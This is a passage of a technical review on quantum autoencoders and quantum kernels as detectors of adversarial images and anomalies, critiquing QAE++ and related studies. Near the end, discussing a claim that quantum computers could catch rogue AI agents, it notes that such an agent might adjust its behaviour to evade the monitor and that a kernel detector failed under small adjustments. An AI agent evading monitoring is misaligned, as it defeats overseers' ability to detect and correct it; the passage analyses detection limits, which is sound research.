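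F(x) is the probability that measuring all the trash qubits gives only zeros. One can estimate it by running the SWAP test against fresh qubits in the zero state, or by measuring the trash qubits directly and counting how often they are all zero. Ngairangbam, Spannowsky and Takeuchi (2021), in *Anomaly detection in high-energy physics using a quantum autoencoder*, tried both on an IBM quantum computer. The direct measurement agreed better with their simulation because its shorter circuit suffered less from noise.

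Encoding fidelity is not quite the same as the fidelity between the input and its restored version. To see how they are related, write the encoder's output as

U|x⟩ = √F · |a⟩|0…0⟩ + √(1 − F) · |r⟩

where |a⟩ is a state of the kept qubits and |r⟩ collects every part in which at least one trash qubit is 1. Working through the replacement and the decoder gives a restoration fidelity of F·(F + (1 − F)·s). Here s is a number from 0 to 1 that says how closely the kept qubits in |r⟩ resemble |a⟩. The restoration fidelity therefore lies between F² and F. An encoding fidelity of 0.95 guarantees a restoration fidelity of at least 0.90.

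### What a low score means

Suppose every training picture has four pixels, as in the earlier example, with ink only in the middle two, so that its state is a|01⟩ + b|10⟩. A controlled-NOT gate flips the second qubit when the first is 1, and a NOT gate then flips the second qubit in every case. The resulting state is (a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)|0⟩. The first qubit now holds the whole picture and the second is always 0, so F is 1.

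The attacker's version of the picture had pixel values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. The same encoder sends the two outer pixels to states in which the trash qubit is 1. Their share of the total squared length is 0.02/1.08, so F falls to 0.981. The attacker also changed the middle pixels from 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.5 and 0.9. Changing only these would have left F at 1, because the encoder sends them to states in which the trash qubit is 0.

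The same holds for any quantum autoencoder with amplitude encoding. The inputs that it can compress perfectly form a subspace with 2ᵏ dimensions, and

F(x) = ‖P x‖² / ‖x‖²

where P projects the list of pixel values onto that subspace. The score is the share of the picture's squared length that the subspace contains. Principal component analysis, a standard classical method of compression, produces a score of the same form when it is applied without first subtracting the average picture. It also finds the best possible subspace of a given size, so no encoder circuit, however deep, can achieve a higher average fidelity on the training images.

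The decoder mostly restores the part of the picture inside the subspace and loses the part outside. An autoencoder can therefore also purify an input, removing some of the perturbation before the picture reaches a classifier. But purification and the score both depend on the perturbation lying outside the subspace. A perturbation inside it survives the decoder and leaves no trace in the trash qubits.

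### Earlier use in particle physics

Physicists have used this score to look for unusual particle collisions. They train the autoencoder on simulated collisions that follow known physics, and a collision that compresses badly may indicate something new. *Semisupervised Anomaly Detection using Support Vector Regression with Quantum Kernel* (2023) credits Kottmann, Metz, Fraxanet and Baldelli with introducing the quantum autoencoder for anomaly detection. Ngairangbam and colleagues believed theirs was the first study to apply the method to ordinary data rather than quantum states.

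They described each collision with four measured quantities and trained on collisions that produce pairs of top quarks. The signals to find were decays of a hypothetical heavy Higgs particle. In simulation, their quantum autoencoder separated these signals from the top-quark collisions better than a classical autoencoder with the same inputs, and it reached its best performance with only ten training collisions. It had on the order of 10 parameters, compared with about 1,000 in the classical network. *Qutrits for physics at the LHC* (Carou Laiño, Chobanova and Lucio Martínez, 2025) describes the method as widely used for anomaly detection. *Classical Hardware Acceleration of Quantum Autoencoders for Real-Time Anomaly Detection* (2026) presents a version with 23 parameters that scores collisions directly from nine trash-qubit measurements.

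In *Quantum Autoencoder on Real Hardware for New Physics Searches at Muon Colliders*, Zhang and Yang (2026) ran a six-qubit autoencoder on the Tianyan176 quantum computer, with 2,000 shots per collision. They measured the restoration fidelity instead of the trash qubits. A randomly chosen anomalous collision scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one 87 to 93 percent of the time, depending on the collision energy. That is a decent result for a noisy device without error correction. But when they used the score to estimate the limits an experiment could set on the new interactions, those limits were 2.0 to 6.4 percent wider than the ones from conventional cuts on the photons' momenta. They had also used anomalous collisions to choose among candidate autoencoders, which would not be possible in a search for unknown physics.

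New particles don't try to look ordinary. An attacker might, so good results on collisions are only weak evidence about adversarial examples.

### QAE++ step by step

*Defending Quantum Classifiers against Adversarial Perturbations through Quantum Autoencoders* (Andrews, Sanjaya and Mishra, 2026) applies the idea to adversarial images. Its system, QAE++, places a quantum autoencoder in front of a variational quantum classifier. The autoencoder is used to purify the image and to help decide whether to flag it.

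1. The autoencoder compresses and restores the image x. This yields a restored image x̂ and the encoding fidelity F(x).
2. The classifier processes x̂ and produces one output per class, each between −1 and 1. The largest output gives the label.
3. The gap g is the largest output minus the second largest, a rough measure of the classifier's confidence.
4. The two numbers combine into C = F(x) + g/2. Halving the gap puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, like the fidelity.
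5. If C is below a threshold T, QAE++ flags the image as possibly adversarial. Otherwise it returns the label.

C includes the gap because Andrews and colleagues expect the classifier to be less confident when it is wrong, including on attacked images. Any classifier with numerical outputs provides such a gap, so only the first term of C comes from the autoencoder.

They enlarged the MNIST and FMNIST images to 32 by 32 pixels, which gives exactly the 1,024 values that ten qubits hold. The classifiers have 100, 200 or 300 layers. The autoencoder has 120 parameters, enough for four layers of the same kind, and they trained it only on clean images. They built the circuits in PennyLane, a software library for programming and simulating quantum circuits, and report no runs on a quantum device. A real device would need many shots for each image to estimate F(x) and to read out the restored pixels.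 They also do not report k, the number of qubits that the autoencoder keeps. This number matters a great deal because most perturbations fit inside the subspace when k is large, and many clean images fall outside it when k is small.

### Setting the threshold

Andrews and colleagues split each dataset's 10,000 test images into 2,000 for setting T and 8,000 for testing. From the 2,000 clean images they take F₁, the 1st percentile of the encoding fidelities, and ḡ, an average gap. They subtract a small tolerance from each and add the results:

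T = (F₁ − 0.05) + (ḡ − 0.01)/2

The paper's description of ḡ is ambiguous. The text describes it as the average gap over validation images that the classifier gets wrong, but the formula averages over all validation images. Wrong answers usually have smaller gaps, so following the text would give a lower threshold and flag fewer inputs.

A detector that flagged every input with a fidelity below F₁ would have a false-positive rate of about 1 percent. QAE++ does not guarantee this rate, because its decision also depends on the gap, and a wider gap makes an input less likely to be flagged. The formula simplifies to T = F₁ + ḡ/2 − 0.055, so a clean image with a fidelity of exactly F₁ is accepted unless its gap is more than 0.11 below ḡ. If ḡ is close to 0.1977, the average clean gap on MNIST, a clean image with no gap is flagged even if its fidelity is as much as 0.04 above F₁. The false-positive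 rate depends on how fidelity and gap vary together across clean images, which cannot be determined from F₁ and ḡ alone.

The measured false-positive rates are far below 1 percent, which would be 80 of the 8,000 clean test images. With the 100-layer classifier, QAE++ flagged none of the clean MNIST images and 10 of the clean FMNIST images, or 0.1 percent. This is much better than the disagreement rule's rate, but T may be lower than necessary, which would cause QAE++ to miss more attacks. A simple remedy would be to set T to the 1st percentile of C over the 2,000 validation images, which would give a false-positive rate of about 1 percent on similar images.

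### Results on digits and clothing

The averages for MNIST show how the score reacts to a strong attack:

| Images | Encoding fidelity | Gap | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9754 | 0.1977 | 1.07 |
| FGSM at 0.30 | 0.7781 | 0.0513 | 0.80 |

C falls by 0.27, about 0.20 from the fidelity and 0.07 from the gap, so the autoencoder contributes most of the signal at this strength. Andrews and colleagues do not report how well either term would work alone.

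For the 100-layer classifier, Andrews and colleagues also report how many of the 8,000 test images were flagged and how many labels were right. In the table, "right" and "wrong" refer to the label the classifier gave the restored image, whether or not QAE++ then flagged it.

| Images | Accepted, right | Accepted, wrong | Flagged, right | Flagged, wrong | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 6,501 | 1,499 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
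| MNIST, FGSM 0.05 | 6,023 | 1,975 | 1 | 1 | 0.03% |
| MNIST, FGSM 0.10 | 5,270 | 2,608 | 68 | 54 | 1.5% |
| MNIST, FGSM 0.20 | 2,449 | 2,427 | 1,145 | 1,979 | 39% |
| MNIST, FGSM 0.30 | 494 | 503 | 1,252 | 5,751 | 88% |
| FMNIST, clean | 5,153 | 2,837 | 2 | 8 | 0.1% |
| FMNIST, FGSM 0.10 | 3,499 | 4,282 | 4 | 215 | 2.7% |
| FMNIST, FGSM 0.30 | 232 | 5,279 | 27 | 2,462 | 31% |

For attacked images, the last column is the true-positive rate. At a strength of 0.30 on MNIST, QAE++ flagged 7,003 of 8,000 attacked images and no clean ones, but the rate falls quickly as the attack weakens. At 0.05, it flagged two images and accepted 1,975 wrong labels, even though attacks of that strength cut the unprotected classifier's accuracy from 81 to 47 percent.

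A rough calculation shows why weak attacks are hard to detect. Changing each of 1,024 pixels by up to 0.05 adds a perturbation with a squared length of at most 2.56, while a typical MNIST digit has a squared length of around 100. Even if the whole perturbation fell outside the subspace, it would usually lower the fidelity by only 0.02 or 0.03, which is less than the threshold's tolerance of 0.05. A higher threshold would catch more of these attacks, but Andrews and colleagues report results for only one setting, so it is unclear how many more false alarms it would cause.

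On MNIST, QAE++ flagged 87 percent of PGD examples at 0.30 and 36 percent at 0.20, slightly fewer than with FGSM.

The detector is much weaker on FMNIST. At 0.30 it accepted 5,511 attacked images, and the label was wrong for 5,279 of them (96 percent). One likely reason is that clothing fills more of the frame than a pen stroke does, so the same ε changes the image proportionally less. Clean images of clothing are also more varied, which may lower F₁ and therefore the threshold.

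### Separating purification from flagging

Andrews and colleagues report an accuracy of 78.06 percent for QAE++ on MNIST against FGSM at 0.30. This figure counts an image as a success if QAE++ accepts a correct label or flags a wrong one. Of the 6,245 successes, 5,751 were flagged errors. Only 494 images, or 6.2 percent of the total, were accepted with the correct label. About half of the labels QAE++ accepted were wrong.

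The counts make it possible to separate the two effects for the 100-layer MNIST classifier under FGSM. The last column gives the score, by the same way of counting, of a trivial detector that flags every image:

| Attack strength | Right labels, no defence | Right labels, autoencoder only | QAE++, accepted and right | QAE++, reported accuracy | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 46.6% | 75.3% | 75.3% | 75.3% | 24.7% |
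| 0.10 | 18.2% | 66.7% | 65.9% | 66.6% | 33.3% |
| 0.15 | 4.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% | 58.1% | 43.2% |
| 0.20 | 0.7% | 44.9% | 30.6% | 55.4% | 55.1% |
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 31.1% | 13.9% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| 0.30 | 0.0% | 21.8% | 6.2% | 78.1% | 78.2% |

Purification provides nearly all the benefit against weak and moderate attacks. At an attack strength of 0.10, it raises the share of correct labels from 18 to 67 percent, while the flag catches 54 errors but discards 68 correct labels, a slight net loss. The flag helps only from about 0.15 upwards. The reported accuracy falls until 0.20 and then rises as the attack gets stronger, because QAE++ flags many more wrong labels and each one counts as a success. At 0.25 and 0.30, flagging every input would score slightly higher than QAE++.

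The flag still has some use. At a perturbation strength of 0.30, it caught 92 percent of the wrong labels, and refusing to answer may well be the best response to an image so badly altered. Andrews and colleagues point out that rejecting every adversarial image, whatever its label, might be preferable in some applications. But at that strength the flag also discarded 1,252 of the 1,746 labels that purification had made right, which removed most of the benefit of purification.

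Rejections also account for most of the claimed improvement of up to 68 percent for QAE++ over a classical autoencoder. The figure matches the results for the 300-layer MNIST classifier under FGSM at 0.30, where QAE++ scores 76.35 percent, the quantum autoencoder without the flag 18.66 percent, and the classical autoencoder 8.51 percent. About 10 of the 68 percentage points therefore come from better purification and 58 from flagging errors, which the classical system could not do.

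The classical autoencoder is also a weakened version of an existing defence. In *Classical Autoencoder Distillation of Quantum Adversarial Manipulations*, Khatun and Usman (2025) trained theirs to turn attacked images back into the clean originals. At an attack strength of 0.3, it raised a quantum classifier's accuracy from 0 to 80 percent on MNIST and to 65 percent on FMNIST, counting only correct labels. Andrews and colleagues retrained this kind of network on clean images only, and it then reached 15 percent on MNIST with the 100-layer classifier. Their choice was fair, because their own autoencoder had not been trained on attacked images either, and training on one kind of attack may not help against others. Even so, the quantum autoencoder purified attacked images better than the classical one only on MNIST. On FMNIST, the classical one produced more correct labels at every attack strength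 and with every classifier. The classical autoencoder had 91,424 parameters, about 760 times as many as the quantum one.

Andrews and colleagues also tested a mixture of 800 clean images and 7,200 attacked ones. On MNIST with the 100-layer classifier, QAE++ scored 65.6 percent, compared with 52.0 percent for the quantum autoencoder alone and 45.6 percent for the classical one. On FMNIST, QAE++ and the classical autoencoder were nearly tied at 41.2 percent. The mixture favours any system that gets credit for rejecting errors, because nine in ten images were adversarial, whereas most inputs in ordinary use would be clean.

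### Which model the attacks targeted

An attacker who wants to defeat QAE++ would compute the gradient through the whole system, so that the perturbation still works after the autoencoder has restored the image. Andrews and colleagues don't state explicitly whether their attacks did this, in either the April preprint or the July 2026 version, but their description suggests that they attacked only the classifier. They call the classifier the model under attack, and in the mixed test they give the same attacked images to every defence. The attacks also reduce the undefended classifier's accuracy to almost zero, as expected if they were computed directly on it.

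If so, the experiments measure how well QAE++ handles attacks designed without taking the autoencoder into account. Nothing confines their perturbations to the subspace that the autoencoder preserves. The part outside the subspace lowers the fidelity and is removed from the restored image, which helps both flagging and purification. An attacker who knew about the autoencoder could try to keep the perturbation inside the subspace and widen the gap between the wrong label and the others, which would raise C.

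## Measuring similarity to known inputs with quantum kernels

A quantum kernel compares an input directly with individual known inputs, whereas a quantum autoencoder compresses the input and scores how well it fits a subspace learned from the training pictures. The kernel's value is high when the quantum states encoding the two inputs are similar. A detector can use this value to flag any input that is too unlike a stock of clean examples, or it can train on both clean and perturbed examples to learn to tell them apart.

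### Fidelity kernels and projected kernels

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. The most common quantum version, the fidelity kernel, is the squared overlap of the two encoding states. A SWAP test can estimate this value, but most experiments use the inversion test, which needs half as many qubits. The computer runs the encoding circuit for x, then runs the encoding circuit for x′ in reverse, and measures every qubit. The probability of reading only zeros equals k(x, x′). If the inputs are identical, the second circuit undoes the first and every shot gives zeros.

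Suppose a circuit encodes a number x by rotating a single qubit, which gives the state cos(x/2)|0⟩ + sin(x/2)|1⟩. For x = 0.5 the amplitudes are 0.969 and 0.247, and for x′ = 2.5 they are 0.315 and 0.949. The overlap is 0.969 · 0.315 + 0.247 · 0.949 = 0.540, and its square, the kernel value, is 0.292. The kernel for this encoding is cos²((x − x′)/2), so it depends only on the difference between the two numbers.

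A projected kernel does not compare the full states. The computer encodes each input separately and measures the average reading of each qubit, usually along three axes. An ordinary computer then compares the two lists of averages, f(x) and f(x′):

k(x, x′) = exp(−γ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²)

The constant γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For the one-qubit encoding, the three averages are sin x, 0 and cos x, and the squared distance between two such lists is 2 − 2cos(x − x′), as Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Readout Dependent Parameter Identifiability of Quantum Kernels*, work out. This gives the following values:

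| Inputs | Fidelity kernel | Projected kernel, γ = 1 | Projected kernel, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.905 |
| 0.5 and 2.5 | 0.292 | 0.059 | about 5 in 10 trillion |

A change of 0.1, a common attack strength, barely affects the fidelity kernel. A larger γ makes the projected kernel more sensitive to such a change, but also greatly exaggerates ordinary differences between inputs.

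Some fidelity kernels have simple classical formulas. With amplitude encoding and real pixel values, the kernel is (x · x′)² / (‖x‖² ‖x′‖²), which an ordinary computer can compute for two MNIST digits with a few thousand multiplications. A quantum computer could help only with encodings whose kernels are hard to compute classically.

The kernel values then go to a classical algorithm, usually a support vector machine (SVM). It gives each training input xᵢ a weight αᵢ and a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, and classifies a new input by the sign of

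f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

where b is a constant fitted in training. The usual classical choice for k is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), whose width σ the user has to tune.

### Learning from normal inputs only

A detector that learns only from clean inputs needs no examples of the attack, which is useful when nobody knows which attack to expect. In *Quantum Support Vector Regression for Robust Anomaly Detection* (2025), Tscharke, Wendlinger and colleagues tested such a detector at Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute. Their model uses a fidelity kernel and learns to reproduce normal inputs. It flags a new input as an anomaly if the reproduction error is large.

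The experiments used ten real datasets and one artificial one. The real ones included credit card transactions, network traffic, MNIST and FMNIST. Principal component analysis reduced every input to five numbers. The measure of quality was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal input. An AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking.

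On a 27-qubit IBM computer the mean AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.76 in a noiseless simulation. The hardware did better than the simulation on the credit card and network intrusion data, and Tscharke and colleagues suggest that noise helped the model generalise. Chance may be a simpler explanation, because each test set had only 25 normal and 25 anomalous inputs, which gives an AUC of 0.75 a standard error of about 0.07.

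These anomalies were events such as fraudulent payments and network intrusions, not adversarial examples built to fool another model. The hardware results therefore show that the kernel score carries some information about unusual inputs, but not whether it would detect a small perturbation of a normal input.

### Attacks on the kernel score

Tscharke and colleagues then attacked the detector in simulation, using PGD to make anomalies look normal and normal inputs look anomalous. At a strength of 0.01, the AUC fell on every dataset except the artificial one. The worst case was DoH, a dataset of encrypted web-address look-ups, where it fell from 0.67 to 0.06. A strength of 0.3 almost completely reversed the detector's ranking of normal and anomalous inputs on all eleven datasets.

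The DoH figure overstates the general problem because inputs in that dataset vary so little that a change of 0.01 is about ten times their variance. Tscharke and colleagues also point out that, with only five numbers per input, a strong attack may change a sample's true class, so the measured drops are upper limits. The damage varied widely between the image datasets. In their comparison of models with and without adversarial training, the attack cut the ordinary model's AUC from 0.67 to 0.07 on MNIST, but only from 0.88 to 0.74 on FMNIST.

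Adversarial training did little to help. Averaged over the eleven datasets, it raised the AUC under attack from 0.28 to 0.31 and lowered the AUC on unperturbed inputs from 0.75 to 0.71. Tscharke and colleagues attribute this to the training set, which contains only normal inputs, so the model never learns what a perturbed anomaly looks like.

Some researchers have hoped that noise in quantum hardware might blur adversarial perturbations. Tscharke and colleagues simulated six kinds of noise at many strengths and found no clear benefit. At an attack strength of 0.1, heavy noise typically raised the AUC to about 0.5, but only because the noisy model's output was close to random. They computed the attacks on the noiseless model, so noise didn't clearly help even against attacks that didn't account for it.

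Montalbano and Banchi (2024), in *Quantum Adversarial Learning for Kernel Methods*, show how an attacker gets the gradient. The output f(x) is a weighted sum of kernel values, and for common encodings its gradient is a sum of differences between kernel values at slightly shifted inputs. The same circuit that runs the classifier can supply these. Each step of the attack then moves the input by

δ = −y · |f(x)| · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

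where y is the current label, +1 or −1. If f were linear, one step would land exactly on the boundary between the classes. Because f is curved, the attacker repeats the step until the label changes.

Montalbano and Banchi tested this in simulation on ten-qubit classifiers that told scans of hands from scans of breasts, using 600 medical images. Before the attack, the classifiers were right on 99 or 100 percent of the 100 test images. Montalbano and Banchi then made 50 adversarial images for each classifier, added 41 to the training set and kept nine for testing. The original classifiers got all nine wrong, and the retrained ones got them all right. This was better than Tscharke and colleagues achieved with adversarial training, probably because the training set here contained labelled examples of both classes. But the nine images came from the attack on the original classifier, so the perfect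 score does not show how well the retrained one would resist a new attack. Attacks designed for a classical network can also work on quantum classifiers. In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026), such attacks reduced a quantum SVM to the level of random guessing.

Montalbano and Banchi also ran one retrained classifier on an IBM quantum computer for a single image, which it classified correctly. This required comparing the image with all 541 training images at 1,024 shots each, for a total of 553,984 shots, and took about eight minutes. A detector that checked every input this way would be very slow, although it could save some time by skipping training images with a weight of zero.

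### Malware traffic and damaged products

Two studies from October 2026 tested quantum kernels on anomalies that nobody had optimised to evade the kernel. In *Pareto-optimal quantum kernel selection for unsupervised anomaly detection on real malware beaconing*, Micah, Milazzo and colleagues (2026) looked for the periodic messages that an infected computer exchanges with its controller's server. They trained a one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around normal data, on 200 normal network connections described by six features each. They had no labelled malware to tune on, so they chose the settings that best separated held-out normal traffic from random artificial points.

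| Kernel | AUC, noiseless simulation | AUC, 20-qubit IQM processor |
|---|---|---|
| Classical RBF | 0.765 | not applicable |
| Fidelity | 0.840 | 0.532 |
| Projected | 0.777 | 0.612 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because Micah and colleagues grouped connections by source and destination for the simulated results but not for the hardware ones. They also used the hardware test data to choose one setting of the projected kernel, which inflates its result. Even so, the fidelity kernel performed close to chance on the hardware.

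The simulated fidelity kernel beat a tuned classical kernel by a decent margin. To find out whether the gain was specifically quantum, Micah and colleagues calculated the geometric difference g, which is small when the classical kernel can reproduce the pattern of similarities that the quantum kernel finds in the training data. If g is far below √N, where N is the number of training inputs, theory predicts that the classical kernel can do about as well or better. Here g was 4.3 and √N was 14.1. They found no evidence that the improvement was quantum in origin, because the classical kernel might close the gap with more training data.

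Some projected kernels had a much larger g, up to 272, but this meant little. The kernel with the largest g had a very high γ, so it treated almost any two different inputs as unrelated, as a classical RBF kernel with a very narrow width does. This projected kernel had an AUC of 0.738, below the classical baseline. When Micah and colleagues searched for a compromise between a large g and good expected detection, the best projected kernel reached an AUC of 0.782, only slightly better than the baseline.

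The study by Park and colleagues is mainly mathematical, but an appendix reports a test on images of damaged products, covering 46 categories of objects from five industrial collections. For each category, the detector had four pictures of undamaged objects and scored a new picture by its average similarity to them, using an eight-qubit projected kernel. The AUC was 51.2 percent before the researchers trained the circuit's adjustable gates and 46.3 percent afterwards, so the score was never much better than guessing.

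The kernel may be only partly responsible for the poor result. A classical image network first turned each picture into 768 numbers, and a random projection then cut these to eight. Four pictures are also very few for setting the scale of the inputs. The training objective rewarded similarity among the undamaged pictures and variation among unlabelled ones, but Park and colleagues note that more variation does not necessarily separate damaged objects from undamaged ones. They present the result as a limit of this set-up, not of quantum kernels in general. It still matters for detectors of adversarial perturbations, because qubits are scarce and most designs have to compress a picture heavily. Compression that discards a visible scratch may well discard a perturbation of 0.05 per pixel too.

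### Quadri's support vector machine

Training on perturbed examples might make the task easier, since the kernel machine can then learn what the attack looks like. The most favourable published figure comes from Quadri's (2025) doctoral thesis at Victoria University in Australia, *Adversarial Training for Machine Learning Classifiers Against Multiple Adversaries*. Quadri reports in the abstract that a quantum SVM reached 70.6 percent accuracy on perturbed MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, compared with 51 percent for a classical SVM with an RBF kernel.

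Whether this is a detection result depends on what the labels mean. Chapter 6 of the thesis describes the data as two classes from each collection, "one as benign data the other as adversarial data". If Quadri perturbed the images in one class and left the other clean, the SVM could have separated the classes by subject, without detecting any perturbation. Elsewhere, the chapter defines accuracy on adversarial data as the share of perturbed inputs that get their true label, which suggests that the SVMs were classifying the images by subject. On either reading, the experiment did not test whether the SVM could separate clean and perturbed versions of the same images.

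The comparison between the two kernels is also uneven. Quadri built the attack from the gradient of the classical SVM, so it targeted the classical model directly and was only transferred to the quantum one. The quantum SVM used four features per image, compared with eight for the classical SVM, and the extra compression may have removed part of the perturbation. Quadri does not report the number of images or any tuning of the RBF kernel's width. The printed formula for the attack has the wrong sign and would push an image deeper into its own class, but this is presumably an error only in the text, since the attack did lower both models' accuracies.

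The figure of 70.6 percent does not appear in the chapter's tables, which give accuracy after different numbers of attack steps. The classical SVM in these tables had been through adversarial training:

| Attack steps | MNIST, classical | MNIST, quantum | CIFAR-10, classical | CIFAR-10, quantum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 81% | 70% | 72% | 74% |
| 30 | 51% | 73% | 45% | 62% |
| 100 | 51% | 61% | 40% | 55% |
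| 300 | 46% | 49% | 32% | 47% |

Quadri describes the quantum SVM as consistently more accurate, but on MNIST the classical one was ahead by 11 percentage points at 25 steps. If the two classes are equally common, guessing gives about 50 percent accuracy, so by 300 steps the quantum SVM was essentially no better than guessing. Strangely, the classical SVM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 72 to 45 percent between 25 and 30 steps, although the average perturbation became slightly smaller. A small test set could produce such a drop, but this can't be checked without the number of images.

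The experiment therefore gives some evidence that attacks on an RBF kernel transfer imperfectly to a quantum kernel with different input features. It provides no false-positive or true-positive rate. Measuring those rates would require clean and perturbed versions of each test image, labeled as such, with both kernels tuned and given the same features.

### Kernel concentration

All the kernels in these experiments except Montalbano and Banchi's used few qubits. Adding more creates a problem called exponential concentration. Two randomly chosen states of n qubits have an average fidelity of 1/2ⁿ, which is about 3 percent for five qubits, 0.1 percent for ten and one in a million for twenty. An encoding that scatters inputs widely over the possible states behaves much like a random choice, so its kernel gives nearly the same tiny value to every pair of different inputs.

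This makes a detector's score useless. A table of kernel values for all pairs of training inputs has ones on the diagonal, because each input is identical to itself, and practically zeros everywhere else. *Non-variational supervised quantum kernel methods*, a review by Tanner, Kam and Wang (2026), explains that a model trained on such a table cannot generalise. A new clean image is then as unlike the stored examples as an adversarial one, so no threshold can separate them.

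Limited precision on a real device makes this worse. If the true value is one in a million, an estimate from 1,000 shots will almost always be zero, whatever the inputs. *Exponential concentration in quantum kernel methods* (Thanasilp, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the number of shots needed to tell concentrated values apart grows exponentially with the number of qubits.

Simulations can hide the problem because they compute exact values. In one simulated run by Tscharke and colleagues, with deliberately miscalibrated gates, the average kernel value was 0.00001800 for one class and 0.00001796 for the other. Estimating a single kernel value with a standard error as small as that difference would take roughly 11 billion shots.

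*Local and Multi-Scale Strategies to Mitigate Exponential Concentration in Quantum Kernels* (2026) lists several causes of concentration: highly expressive encodings, entanglement, noise, and measurements that involve all the qubits at once. Projected kernels avoid the last of these by measuring qubits individually, but strong entanglement can still make them concentrate. Entanglement pushes each qubit's average readings towards zero for every input, so the projected kernel gives every pair of inputs a value close to 1.

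The usual remedy is to shrink the inputs before encoding them, which keeps the states closer together. Suppose each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit sets the angle of its own qubit, as in the one-qubit example. For a small pixel difference d, cos²(d/2) is close to exp(−d²/4), so the kernel for the whole picture is roughly exp(−‖x − x′‖²/4). Two different digits often have a squared distance of around 100, which makes their kernel value about one in 100 billion. Multiplying every pixel by 0.2 before encoding raises the kernel value to about 0.37, which a few hundred shots can estimate well.

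But exp(−‖x − x′‖²/4) is a classical RBF kernel with a fixed width, and shrinking the inputs makes the approximation even better. An ordinary computer could already handle this encoding easily, so shrinking the inputs sacrifices no quantum advantage. For more complicated encodings, Tanner and colleagues report that shrinking the inputs compromises the potential quantum advantage. The need to choose a scale also contradicts Quadri's suggestion that quantum kernels, unlike RBF kernels, need no manual tuning, since the scale of the inputs plays the same role as the RBF width.

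Concentration may also help attackers. Montalbano and Banchi expect the output f(x) to be close to zero for many inputs when kernel values are nearly constant, so that a small perturbation is enough to change the label. They did not test this, because the kernel values in their experiment were well spread out.

### The claim from Oxford Quantum Circuits

Companies that build quantum computers are more optimistic about anomaly detection. Ahmed (2026) interviewed Gerald Mullally, the head of Oxford Quantum Circuits, for the *Fortune* column *Catching rogue agents and preventing cyberattacks*. Mullally named anomaly detection as the first area in which quantum computers will have an advantage, and said they could have "a profound impact" on identifying the anomalous behaviour of rogue AI agents. He expects this between 2028 and 2031, when machines should be able to run millions of steps before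 errors make the results unreliable.

His explanation is that a quantum computer moves data to "a higher dimensional plane", revealing relationships that a classical computer would miss. Kernels do map data into higher-dimensional spaces, but classical kernels can do this too. The RBF kernel, for example, corresponds to a space with infinitely many dimensions, and an ordinary computer evaluates it with one short formula. More dimensions also don't automatically make anomalies easier to find. Concentration occurs because the space of quantum states is so large that, without careful design, every input ends up far from every other.

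A narrower claim is more plausible. Tanner and colleagues describe problems with special mathematical structure for which quantum kernels have a provable advantage, and a particular kind of anomaly might have a suitable structure. Nobody has shown this for fraud, malware or the activity logs of AI agents. The review describes efficient classical simulations of quantum kernels that rule out an exponential advantage for realistic data structures. A rogue agent might also adjust its behaviour to avoid the monitor, and the kernel detector at Fraunhofer failed under very small adjustments.

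Mullally's timetable depends on lower error rates, which would help, because noise probably accounts for much of the fall in the fidelity kernel's AUC from 0.840 in simulation to 0.532 on the IQM processor. But the noiseless simulation by Micah and colleagues, run on an ordinary computer, already shows what an error-free machine would achieve with those six features. An advantage over ordinary computers would have to come from kernels with too many qubits to simulate, and concentration is hardest to avoid in those kernels.

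## What a quantum measurement can reveal about a small perturbation

The disagreement rule, the quantum autoencoder and the kernel detectors all measure qubits that encode the input. Quantum theory limits what any such measurement can reveal, whatever circuit comes before it. The basic limit applies to an observer who must decide which of two known states a device has prepared. Barnett and Croke (2008), in *Quantum state discrimination*, a review of the subject, give the lowest possible error rate as

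P_error = ½ (1 − √(1 − 4 p₀ p₁ F))

where F is the fidelity of the two states, and p₀ and p₁ are their probabilities before the measurement. This is the Helstrom bound. If the two states are equally likely, it gives the success rate of ½(1 + T) mentioned earlier, where T is the trace distance √(1 − F). With n copies of the unknown state, Fⁿ replaces F, so the success rate rises to ½(1 + √(1 − Fⁿ)).

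### A digit with every pixel changed

Suppose an MNIST digit has length ‖x‖ = 9.2, a typical value, and an attacker changes each of its 784 pixels by ε. Suppose also that the perturbation is at right angles to the image, meaning that the products of matching entries add up to zero. The perturbation then has length 28ε, and the fidelity between the clean and perturbed states is

F = 9.2² / (9.2² + (28ε)²)

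| Attack strength | Fidelity | Success with one copy | Copies for 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.915 | 65% | 19 |
| 0.05 | 0.977 | 57.5% | 73 |
| 0.01 | 0.9991 | 51.5% | about 1,800 |

For small perturbations, halving ε roughly quadruples the number of copies needed for detection. Real attacks are probably harder to detect than this one. A background pixel at 0 cannot get darker, so the attacker often has to change some pixels by less than ε. Amplitude encoding also removes any part of the perturbation that scales every pixel by the same factor.

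A larger picture does not make the perturbation easier to detect. Dividing the formula through by the number of pixels gives F = 1/(1 + (ε/r)²), where r is the root-mean-square pixel value, about 0.33 here, so the fidelity depends only on the ratio of ε to r. But in a nearly linear classical network, the effects of small changes add up across pixels, so a high-resolution picture may be easy to attack even though the attack is no more visible in a single copy of the quantum state.

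Rare attacks are even harder to detect. If one input in 100 is perturbed at a strength of 0.1, the best measurement on one copy is wrong about 0.91 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for accepting every input without measuring. Barnett and Croke note that in some discrimination problems the best strategy is to guess the more likely state without measuring.

### Not knowing the clean image

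These figures overstate what a real detector can achieve, because choosing the best measurement requires knowing both candidate states. Someone who had the clean image could simply compare it with the input pixel by pixel and detect any difference with certainty. A real detector has only the input and some general knowledge of what clean and perturbed inputs look like.

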